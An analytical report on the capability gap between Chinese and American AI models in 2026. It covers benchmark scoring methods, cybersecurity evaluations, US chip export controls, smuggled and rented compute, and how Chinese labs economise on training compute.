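Here θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results.

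The odds of success, p/(1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ) under this formula. Dividing one model's odds on a task by another's cancels the difficulty, δ, and leaves e^(θ₁ − θ₂). A given difference in ability therefore multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task.

CAISI scores models on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, a 460-point gap that gives GPT-5.5 roughly 12 times the odds.

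How much this raises the success rate depends on the task, so GPT-5.5 isn't 12 times as likely to succeed. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. If DeepSeek V4 succeeds 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 58% of the time. If DeepSeek V4 succeeds 90% of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 99% of the time, which looks like a small improvement even though the difference in ability is the same.

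The scores on the nine tests vary a great deal:

| Test | Field | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity | 71% | 32% |
| PortBench | Software engineering | 78% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 81% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Natural sciences | 96% | 90% |
| FrontierScience | Natural sciences | 79% | 74% |
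| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 96% |

The odds ratios calculated from this table are well below 12. The cybersecurity test, for example, gives about five. Some of this shortfall is expected, because the tasks in a benchmark range from ones both models nearly always solve to ones both nearly always fail, and averaging over them hides part of the difference on any single task.

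V4 did much better in DeepSeek's own technical report. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, it was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. V4 was therefore two or eight months behind, depending on the tests.

### Is the eight-month figure fair?

CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce, which also restricts China's access to advanced chips. CAISI developed two of the three tests on which DeepSeek V4 did worst, and one of them, PortBench, is not public, so outsiders can't check it. An agency in this position could easily pick tests that make a Chinese model look bad.

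CAISI responds that it committed to its overall set of tests beforehand and did not select any by their results. It also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on one test, GPQA-Diamond, which makes a faulty set-up unlikely. It gave all the models the same budgets and the same software for working through longer tasks.

This is a good answer to the charge of cherry-picking, but the weights still affect the result. CAISI weights the five fields equally. Cybersecurity and abstract reasoning have one test each in the table and mathematics has three, so the three tests with the widest gaps carry half the weight. DeepSeek V4 would be much closer to GPT-5.5 if only science and mathematics counted. CAISI also estimated the cybersecurity score from a subset of the tasks.

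Another problem is that the formula uses a single number to describe how good a model is at everything. That fits DeepSeek V4 poorly, because it equals GPT-5.5 on one mathematics contest but gets less than half of GPT-5.5's score in cybersecurity. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking showed the same pattern when CAISI tested it in late 2025. It slightly beat GPT-5 on one mathematics test, 93.1 to 91.8, but scored 40 to GPT-5's 73.5 on a cybersecurity test.

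Other evidence supports CAISI's finding that Chinese models do worse on tests their developers haven't seen. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks on the forum LessWrong, puts open models four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Epoch AI considers it plausible that developers of open models tune them more aggressively to public tests, and warns that its own estimates may therefore understate the gap. But private tests may also just measure different skills. In PortBench, for example, models must rewrite whole programs in another language, which is harder to practise for than a multiple-choice question.

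Overall, eight months looks like a fair estimate for a broad mix of skills, though probably a high one for mathematics and science.

### Why a gap of 3% can still mean months

In October 2026 Robert Lea, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, reported that the top Chinese models were 3% behind their American rivals. He used LiveBench, which scores models on questions, puzzles and other tasks. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, released in September, scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. According to The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*, the gap had been about 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year.

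Converting this percentage into months requires knowing when an American model first scored 81.1. The lag is about a month if that happened in August, and eight months if it happened in January. The ranking makes Chinese models look weaker than the percentage does, since V4.1 Flash came sixth and only three of the top 15 models were Chinese.

Scores also bunch together as models approach the maximum. CAISI's mathematics tests are an extreme case: two models score within three points of each other, though CAISI puts them 460 points apart overall. When the leader has almost nothing left to gain on a test, the follower closes the gap on that test even if it is not improving any faster. The best LiveBench score was 83.4, which still left room to improve, so the fall from 15% to 3% was probably only partly due to bunching and partly real.

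Old tests can also make it look as if China has caught up. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, scored models on a different set of tests for each period. It found that DeepSeek V3 matched GPT-4o in December 2024, with 94.1 points against 95.5. But GPT-4o was no longer the leading model. That same month OpenAI released o1, one of the first reasoning models, which scores about 13 points higher than GPT-4o on the ECI.

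### Kimi K3 and the summer of 2026

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot calls it the world's largest open-weight model, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world's largest open-weight AI model*. Axios wrote in *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* that K3 had "all but erased" the American lead.

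K3 was the first Chinese model to lead Arena's ranking for building the visible parts of websites, which is based on people's preferences. It scored 1,679, ahead of 1,631 for Claude Fable 5. But The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* also reports that K3 solved only about 39% of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics questions, while some models from OpenAI and Anthropic scored close to 90%.

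Moonshot published K3's results on 35 benchmarks. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) noted that 24 of the 35 benchmarks tested vision or agentic work, none tested cybersecurity, and there was little serious mathematics. scaling01 accepted that K3 was comparable to the American frontier in coding, but not that it was better overall.

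The estimated lag also depended on the index. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave K3 57 points and Fable 5 60. scaling01 worked out when American models had matched K3's score on that index and put K3 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. On the ECI, where K3 had a preliminary score of 155.5, the lag was 4.4 to 5.3 months. Agent tasks and short coding problems, which were K3's strengths, made up more than half of the Artificial Analysis index. A firm choosing a model for everyday work may reasonably prefer that index, but the ECI is the better guide to progress towards AGI because it takes more account of how hard each test is and how well it separates good models from better ones.

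The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz judged that K3 was at least four months behind and probably six. He noted that its preliminary ECI score was exactly on the trend line for Chinese models. If so, K3 was about as good as earlier Chinese models should have led people to expect by July 2026, and the shock came mostly from the tests on which it did best.

### From near parity to reports of a widening gap

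The scores from Artificial Analysis then swung widely. The July and September figures come from Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, the October figures from Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), and the late November figures from Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

| Date in 2026 | Chinese model | American model | Gap |
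|---|---|---|---|
| July | Kimi K3, 57 | Claude Fable 5, 60 | 3 |
| September | Kimi K3, 44 | Claude Fable 5.1, 53 | 9 |
| October | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 55 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | 3 |
| Late November | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 47 | Claude Fable 5.2, 65 | 18 |

Artificial Analysis changed its set of tests between July and September, and again before late November. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell from 55 to 47 in a month, though the model had not got worse. Chinese models do less well on some of the added tests, such as one that measures how often a model makes things up. The rest of the change in the gap is real, since Anthropic released a much stronger model in November. You can't tell from the published scores how much of the change came from the new tests and how much from the new model.

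Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, avoided the problem of changing tests by using the firm's Progress Index, which puts all models on a common scale. On 3 December, Fable 5.2 led with 368 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337, a level Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier.

The 93 days include a month in which no stronger open Chinese model came out. When Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the lag was 64 days. Counting from 23 October, when customers could first use the model, it was 52 days. By the same method, at release, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025 and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind. The lag grows by one day each day until the next release, so two figures are comparable only if they are measured at the same point between releases.

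Raschka's measure put the gap at three months in the same weeks that journalists reported it was widening. The measure depends on the date when American models passed K3.1 Pro's level, so the new American model, however good, could not affect it. The gap in points did grow, and was 31 points on Raschka's scale in December. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, had 323 points, a level that closed American models had reached in June. Those closed models took about 12 weeks to gain the 14 points from Ergo's level to K3.1 Pro's, then gained roughly twice as many in only about ten more weeks.

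The nine-month figure in the November reports is weaker evidence than these measurements because it is a forecast. Tom's Hardware describes it as what the gap could become if tighter chip controls and better protection against distillation slow Chinese developers further, and those measures had hardly had time to affect released models. Impressions of the gap moved faster than the measured lag, in both directions. Qian observes that evaluations put Chinese models behind throughout the year, while people kept describing China as catching up or about to win.

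Whether the lag shrank over the year depends on the measure. Raschka's estimates of the lag at release fell, while Epoch's average lag for open models grew slightly. The best reading is that Chinese developers followed new American models somewhat faster in the second half of 2026 than in 2025, at least on public tests, and that American models then improved unusually sharply in November.

### Cybersecurity

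Chinese models have repeatedly done badly in cybersecurity, which governments test closely for security reasons. Britain's AI Security Institute found in July that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025, according to the institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* This is some of the better evidence that China is catching up, since the same institute made both measurements.

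The British institute and CAISI also tested Kimi K3 together in July. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives these average results for a simulated attack on a company network in 32 steps:

- the most capable American models: step 28.5
- Kimi K3: step 17
- GLM-5.2: step 11

On a second test, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The testers had switched off the safeguards on the American models, so these results compare the models' full capabilities rather than what a customer could get them to do. The overall estimate for K3 is less certain than the others because it rests on a single benchmark.

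By October Z.ai had a stronger model, GLM-5.3. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranked it first among open models on Epoch's cybersecurity index, six to seven months behind the best closed models. That is about twice the lag Raschka found for Kimi K3.1 Pro on general tests. The two figures are for different models, but CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 show the same relative weakness in cybersecurity within a single model.

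A model six months behind can still do damage. In a controlled test by Epoch, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

### How long China would need to reach today's American level

All these lags measure the time since American models passed the level that Chinese models have now. The time Chinese developers will need to reach the current American level is more useful for judging who could be first. If the frontier speeds up and Chinese developers do not, that time is longer than the measured lag.

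Progress at the frontier seems to have sped up. Bogaart and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the ECI in November, above what the earlier trend predicted. If the record had risen at 14 points a year from GPT-5.5 Pro's 159 in April, it would have reached about 167. The comparison is rough because Epoch re-estimates old scores as new results come in.

In July, scaling01 estimated that Moonshot was improving by 13.8 points a year. At that pace, it would take about 16 months to go from Kimi K3's 155.5 to 174, reaching that score around November 2027, a year after Anthropic did. Kimi K3.1 Pro was a large upgrade and may already have beaten that pace. Even so, the example shows how a lab with a backward-looking lag of three to five months can still take most of a year to reach the leader's current score.

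Extrapolations of when China will draw level depend heavily on the index. scaling01's trend lines had Chinese models overtaking American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis scores available in July, but never on the ECI. Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, reached a more favourable result for open models in September. Using METR's task lengths at 50% reliability, it estimated that open models were 4.4 months behind closed ones, but that their task lengths were doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates held, open models would draw level in about 11 months.

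That record is too short to rely on. The result depends entirely on small differences between two fitted growth rates, and catching up may get harder near the frontier, where there is no stronger model to learn from. Mozilla also advocates for open models. Still, nobody can use trend lines to rule out Chinese models drawing level on some broad measure in 2027.

Unreleased models are the largest unknown. Anthropic's staff could use its Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, but the public did not get a model with a similar ECI score, Fable 5, until June. Counting Mythos from February would barely change Kimi K3's backward-looking lag, since GPT-5.4 Pro passed K3's level in public nine days later. Early internal access matters more for the race to AGI, because a company can use its best model for research months before outsiders can test it. Chinese companies have unreleased models too, but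 scaling01 thinks American developers test theirs for safety more thoroughly and guesses that this alone could add a month to the gap. The true American lead is therefore probably somewhat longer than the lead in public models.

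## How much do chip shortages hold China back?

About a tenth of the world's AI computing power is in China and more than two-thirds is in the United States. If only computing power mattered, a gap that large would put China's best models roughly 15 months to two years behind, which is much longer than the measured lag. The shortage comes mostly from US export controls, and Chinese factories have so far replaced only a small part of the chips the country can no longer buy.

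### What a frontier lab needs

An AI chip combines a logic die, the piece of silicon that does the calculations, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that feed it data. A frontier lab needs tens of thousands of these chips, a network that lets them work as one machine, and software that keeps them busy. Epoch AI compared Huawei with Nvidia at each step:

| Step | Nvidia and its suppliers | Huawei and its suppliers | China's position |
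|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan) | SMIC | About half the transistor density |
| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | CXMT, XMC | Two generations behind, in small volumes |
| Packaging | TSMC | JCET, Tongfu, Huatian | Relatively strong |
| Networking | Nvidia | Huawei | Its most competitive area |
| Software | Nvidia's CUDA | Huawei's CANN | Years behind |

Chip design is missing from the table because Huawei's designers are capable, but their designs are limited to what Chinese factories can make. Factories print circuits onto silicon with light, and shorter wavelengths print finer lines. The best machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light at a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 for older deep ultraviolet machines. Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines, and export restrictions prevent it from selling them to China.

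SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, has no extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, so it prints its finest layers in several passes with older machines. This is slower, costs more and leaves more room for error. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while TSMC's process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits 224 million. Epoch AI doesn't expect China to have its own EUV machines until after 2030.

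Defects add to the cost, especially for large dies. If defects fall at random with density D, about e^(−DA) of dies with area A have none. In an example from Epoch AI, 70% of phone chips measuring 137 square millimetres work. At the same defect rate, only 12% of dies measuring 800 square millimetres would work. For its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, Huawei replaced two dies of about 665 square millimetres with two of about 400, probably to lose fewer to defects. At the example's defect rate, that would double the share of good dies from 18% to 35%, though a smaller die also does less work.

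SMIC is also slow. JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend chip takes about eight months to go from bare wafer to finished product, while similar chips at TSMC take about three months, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*.

For now, though, memory limits Huawei more than fabrication does. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively put SMIC's advanced capacity at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, and in its baseline forecast Ascend chips need at most 20,000 of them. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, was using only 5,000 wafers a month for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) at the end of 2025.

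### How much Huawei makes

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make about 1.5 million in 2026. Only about 240,000 of the 2026 chips will use Chinese HBM. Another 750,000 will have slower memory, probably also Chinese, and the remaining 510,000 will depend on foreign HBM that Chinese firms stockpiled or smuggled. The stockpile is likely to run out this year.

Analysts compare chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, multiples of the computing power of Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip. Huawei's 1.5 million chips amount to about 880,000 H100-equivalents, and Nvidia's 5.9 million amount to about 23 million. Huawei's output is therefore just under 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the top of Epoch AI's range. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its share would be around 1% in 2028. In a very optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million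 H100-equivalents in 2030, only 12–18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

How far Huawei's chips trail Nvidia's depends on the task. Nvidia's B300 does about seven times as many low-precision calculations per second as Huawei's Ascend 950, and Nvidia's Rubin will do about 17.5 times as many. If the Ascend costs $20,000 and the B300 $40,000, the B300's advantage per dollar shrinks to about 3.4 times. At those prices, the two chips offer the same memory bandwidth per dollar, and memory bandwidth matters most when a model is writing out an answer. Ascend chips are therefore a more reasonable substitute for Nvidia's in answering users than in training models.

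Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by linking more of them. Nvidia connects 72 chips in its fastest network, while Huawei already connects 384 and plans to connect 8,192. Liao's *Do Not Underestimate Jensen Huang's Judgment* argues for judging Huawei by whole systems, not single chips. That is fair, but having 114 times as many chips as Nvidia's system won't make Huawei's planned system 114 times as good. All the chips in Nvidia's rack can exchange data at full speed at once, whereas data for distant chips in Huawei's planned system will pass through shared links that can get congested. Huawei hasn't published measurements showing how much this slows the system down.

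Software has caused the most public failure of Huawei's Ascend chips. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on them, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Tom's Hardware reported in November 2026 that DeepSeek is adopting Ascend chips again and rewriting its software libraries for CANN.

It is hard to tell how far that move has gone. Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports that, in the same month, former OpenAI researcher Will DePue said recent models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had been developed on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from export to China. *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence*, by the supply-chain data vendor WireScreen, counts 22 notable models developed only in China by 2025 and finds that just two were trained on Chinese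 chips.

The delivery company Meituan says it trained a model with one trillion parameters on 50,000 Chinese chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines. If the claim is true, large-scale training on Chinese hardware is already possible, though not necessarily at a competitive cost.

### Four years of changing rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, has tightened and loosened the controls several times:

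- October 2022: BIS restricted exports to China of advanced chips and the equipment to make them. Nvidia designed two weaker chips, the A800 and H800, to stay within the limits, and Chinese companies stockpiled them.
- October 2023: BIS lowered the limits so that they covered those chips too, as Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) sets out. Nvidia replaced them with the still weaker H20.
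- December 2024: BIS added controls on HBM and on more chipmaking equipment.
- January 2025: In its last days, the Biden administration issued the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which extended licensing to much of the world. The Trump administration never enforced it.
- April 2025: The government began to require licences for the H20, then said in July that it would grant them. Nvidia sold no H20s in China in the quarter between, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*.
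- September 2025: BIS extended its trade blacklist to companies that listed firms own. In November it suspended the change for a year, according to the Federal Register (2025).
- January 2026: BIS stopped refusing nearly all licences for certain chips, including Nvidia's H200, and began to judge each application separately, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). A seller may ship China at most half as many of a chip as it ships to American customers, and the US Treasury takes 25% of the revenue.
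- May 2026: BIS confirmed that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries also need licences, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau headquartered* (2026) explains.
- November 2026: BIS restricted the renting of chips outside China.

For much of this period, Chinese developers could legally buy chips that were only somewhat worse than the best. The controls on chipmaking machines and memory have been steadier than those on finished chips.

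### Smuggled and rented chips

Smuggling has been a large source of China's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents entered the country illegally through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's computing power. Trade records also suggest large-scale smuggling. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, but rarely by a factor of six.

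Renting chips abroad was easier and, until November 2026, generally legal. A Chinese lab could train a model in a Malaysian data centre on Nvidia chips that it could not import. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips make up about a fifth of China's compute. They sit in bigger clusters than most chips inside China, so they make up about a third of the compute that can train the most advanced models. This is equivalent to roughly 1.2 million H100s, about as much as Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

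These estimates are rough because cloud companies don't publish who rents their chips. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the total anywhere from 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. About 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants is at three sites in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore.

### The November 2026 rental rule

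BIS released the new rule on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies more than a small amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at the equivalent of about 750 H100s, far too few to train a frontier model. Operators that already serve Chinese customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that report their shipments.

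China's foreign ministry accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security" and promised countermeasures, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*.

Companies reacted quickly, some before the rule came out. Oracle cancelled a planned five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent in early November, and Moonshot reportedly dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four South-East Asian countries.

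The rule has gaps. It doesn't yet cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company could rent chips there. It also exempts systems that only recommend content or products. The company that runs the two largest Johor sites gets 69% of its revenue from a customer that ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance, whose app TikTok depends on recommendations. BIS will have to decide whether such a customer uses its chips only for recommendations.

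How well the rule will be enforced is the biggest unknown. ChinaTalk estimates that each 10% of China's rented compute that the rule blocks will put China's frontier compute a little over a month further behind by the end of 2028. The United States would therefore need to block roughly half of that rented compute to gain the six months in the article's title.

Two Chinese developers already expect delays, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. It instead released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing 750-billion-parameter model, and the new rule could push GLM-5.5 into early 2027 or later. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but expects that to become 12 months or longer if it loses all its overseas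 compute. Its Kimi K4 might then arrive around mid-2027.

The accounts come from unnamed insiders, and chips are only part of the explanation. One insider said GLM-5.5 was late partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation. The delay also began before the rule could have had much effect. Moonshot's estimate is better evidence about chips, because the company reportedly trains its models mainly on rented overseas hardware and could not find enough capacity in China to replace it.

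### Each country's share of AI compute

From 2022 to mid-2026, about 72% of the world's new AI computing power went to the United States and just under 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share was 60–63% in each year from 2022 to 2024, then rose to 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch AI figures in Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*. China's share was higher by number of chips, at 18%, because its average chip is much weaker.

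Other estimates put China's share as high as 15%. These estimates are hard to compare because some count chips by location and others by owner. A chip that ByteDance rents in Johor counts towards Malaysia's total by location, so China's share of use is larger than its share of chips on its own soil. Estimates of the American advantage range from five to 16 times, depending on the method. The figure of 16 comes from 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*.

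National totals also don't show how many chips are in each data centre, which matters for training. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That is 7% of the number at Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, which is the largest in the world.

### How far behind compute alone would put China

This calculation converts a shortage of compute into a time lag. Suppose a lab has a tenth of its rival's training compute, and frontier training compute grows fivefold every year. The rival had the lab's present amount *t* years ago, where 5^*t* = 10, so *t* = log 10 / log 5 ≈ 1.43 years, or about 17 months.

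Both inputs are uncertain. The ratio could be about 7, from Epoch AI's shares, or as high as 16. For growth, EA Crux Project's *Compute & Hardware* gives four- to fivefold a year for training compute since 2010. OpenAI's total compute quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. The computing power of all AI chips sold has grown more slowly, about 2.5 times a year since 2024, as Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, found. These inputs give the following lags in months:

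| Yearly growth | US has 7.2 times as much | 10 times | 16 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 15 | 17 | 21 |
| 4 times | 17 | 20 | 24 |
| 2.5 times | 26 | 30 | 36 |

The first two rows are more realistic for a leading lab today. The last row shows what could happen if labs' compute can no longer grow faster than the chip industry. The same ratio then means a longer lag, because the leader took longer to build its advantage.

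All nine figures are longer than the measured average of about seven months. One reason is that the calculation leaves out improvements in training methods. A Chinese lab can use today's techniques, while the American model it is catching up with was trained with older ones. EA Crux Project reports that the compute needed for a given result halves about every eight months, a gain of 2.8 times a year. Multiplying that by the 4.5-fold annual growth in compute gives a combined gain of about 12.7 times a year, which would put a lab with a sixteenth of the compute 13 months behind.

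*United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, reached the same 13-month figure using scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The institute puts the actual US lead at about 6.5 months and attributes the difference to distillation.

Distillation probably explains some of the remainder, but the remainder also includes every other error in the estimate. US compute is split among several competing labs, and much of it serves users instead of training models. OpenAI, for example, used about half of its compute in 2025 to run its products. A Chinese lab that puts a larger share of its chips into training would be closer to its American rivals than national totals suggest. Uncounted rented and smuggled chips would have the same effect.

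The formula is more useful for judging changes. If compute grows fourfold a year, each doubling of the American advantage adds six months to the lag. A perfectly enforced rental rule would remove a third of China's frontier-usable compute, which would multiply the American advantage by 1.5 and add about three and a half months.

### Do the controls work?

Supporters of the controls argue that compute limits what Chinese labs can try as well as what they can train. In 2024, Sihao Huang told 80,000 Hours about a start-up from Tsinghua University that had published a design very similar to the one behind Sora, OpenAI's video generator, two months before Sora came out. The start-up had not built a video model because it had chosen to work first on images, which needed less computing power. It also lacked OpenAI's data and infrastructure, so more chips might not have been enough.

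The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that if looser controls allowed three million H200s to be exported to China in 2026, they would provide more computing power than China could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. This is consistent with Epoch AI's figures, which imply that three million H200s would provide more than three times the computing power of Huawei's output for the year. The council also claims that even if Huawei increased its output a hundredfold by 2027, it would produce less than half as much as Nvidia. That conflicts with Epoch's figures, which put Huawei's current output at nearly 4% of Nvidia's.

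Anthropic argues that closing the remaining loopholes and stopping distillation could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic competes with Chinese labs and would benefit from such a policy. The compute calculation gives a similar range, but only if Chinese labs lose access to both foreign chips and American models' outputs.

Critics reply that the controls help China's own chip industry. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) recalls that in October 2022 some experts thought the United States was three years or more ahead. The gap has since shrunk to months. Over the same period, local suppliers took over Nvidia's market in China. Huawei expects $12 billion in revenue from AI chips this year, and Cambricon, another Chinese designer, aims to make 500,000 chips in 2026. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has said that the company's share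 in China fell to zero. He has long argued that selling more chips to China would be good for the United States, though it would also be good for Nvidia.

The shrinking gap is weak evidence that the controls failed. Chinese labs trained many of their models on Nvidia chips they had bought before a rule changed, rented abroad or smuggled, so they have hardly faced a real shortage yet.

The argument about domestic chips is stronger. Nvidia's software became good partly because demanding customers kept finding its faults. Epoch AI thinks Chinese labs could now do the same for Huawei, since export controls leave them little choice but to use its chips and strong reason to get the most out of each one. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are starting to train some.

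But selling more Nvidia chips might not have prevented this. The Institute for Progress argues that Beijing would create demand for Huawei's chips anyway, for example by keeping American ones out of critical infrastructure. The State Council had named high-end chips as a national weakness five years before the first controls, which supports this argument. The institute also points out that Huawei's main problem is supply. Huawei can't get enough memory, so having more customers would help it little.

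That makes the controls on machines and memory easier to defend than the ones on finished chips. They limit Huawei's output however many customers it has, but they also push Chinese engineers towards methods that need fewer of the restricted machines. Huawei plans to stack two layers of logic, which would roughly double the number of transistors in a given area without EUV. Many of the tools for this are outside the controls, and China's share of sales at Besi, a Dutch company that makes some of them, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the last quarter.

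Huawei doesn't expect to use stacking in its AI chips until 2030, while Nvidia plans to stack denser chips in 2028. The export controls therefore help the United States mostly in this decade, and most of the harm, a stronger Chinese chip industry, would come in the next. The controls benefit the United States more than they harm it if AGI arrives around 2030, as forecasters on Metaculus expect. If it arrives around 2050, Chinese chipmakers will have had decades to catch up, and the controls may have given them a reason to start sooner.

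## How do Chinese labs stay close with less computing power?

Chinese labs stay within months of the frontier mainly because reaching a known result costs much less than reaching it first. They are also very good at saving compute, and they have probably trained on the outputs of American models. Epoch AI's estimates suggest how large the savings are. The table gives training compute in units of 10^24 arithmetic operations:

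| Model | Country | Released | Training compute | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | US | February 2025 | 33 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated version | China | May 2025 | 4.0 | 142 |
| Qwen3-235B | China | July 2025 | 4.8 | 146 |
| gpt-oss-120b | US | August 2025 | 4.9 | 141 |
| GPT-5 | US | August 2025 | 66 | 150 |
| Kimi K2.5 | China | January 2026 | 5.8 | 148 |

R1 matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet three months after Sonnet's release, with about an eighth of the compute. Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months after GPT-5's release, with about an eleventh of the compute, though Epoch AI labels its compute figure for GPT-5 speculative. Labs outside China also train models with relatively little compute. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b took about as much as Qwen3-235B and scored five points lower, but the margins of error overlap.

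### Running a small part of a large model

Most leading Chinese models use a design called mixture-of-experts. An ordinary "dense" model uses all its parameters to process every token (a word or part of a word). A mixture-of-experts model divides much of each layer into many smaller networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. This lets developers add parameters, which give the model more room for knowledge, without adding much calculation.

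DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, set the pattern for many later Chinese models. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token. In most layers the router chooses eight of 256 experts, and every token also passes through one shared expert. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, and DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

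A dense model with 671 billion parameters would have needed 18 times as much computing power. The real saving is smaller, because a dense model of that size would probably perform better.

The design reduces calculation but not memory use, since every expert has to stay loaded. Chips that hold different experts also have to exchange data constantly. That was awkward for DeepSeek, which trained V3 on Nvidia's H800, an export version with slower links between chips. Its engineers limited each token to experts on at most four servers and reserved part of every chip for communication. They also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which is faster and takes less memory. In their tests, this changed the model's training error by less than 0.25%.

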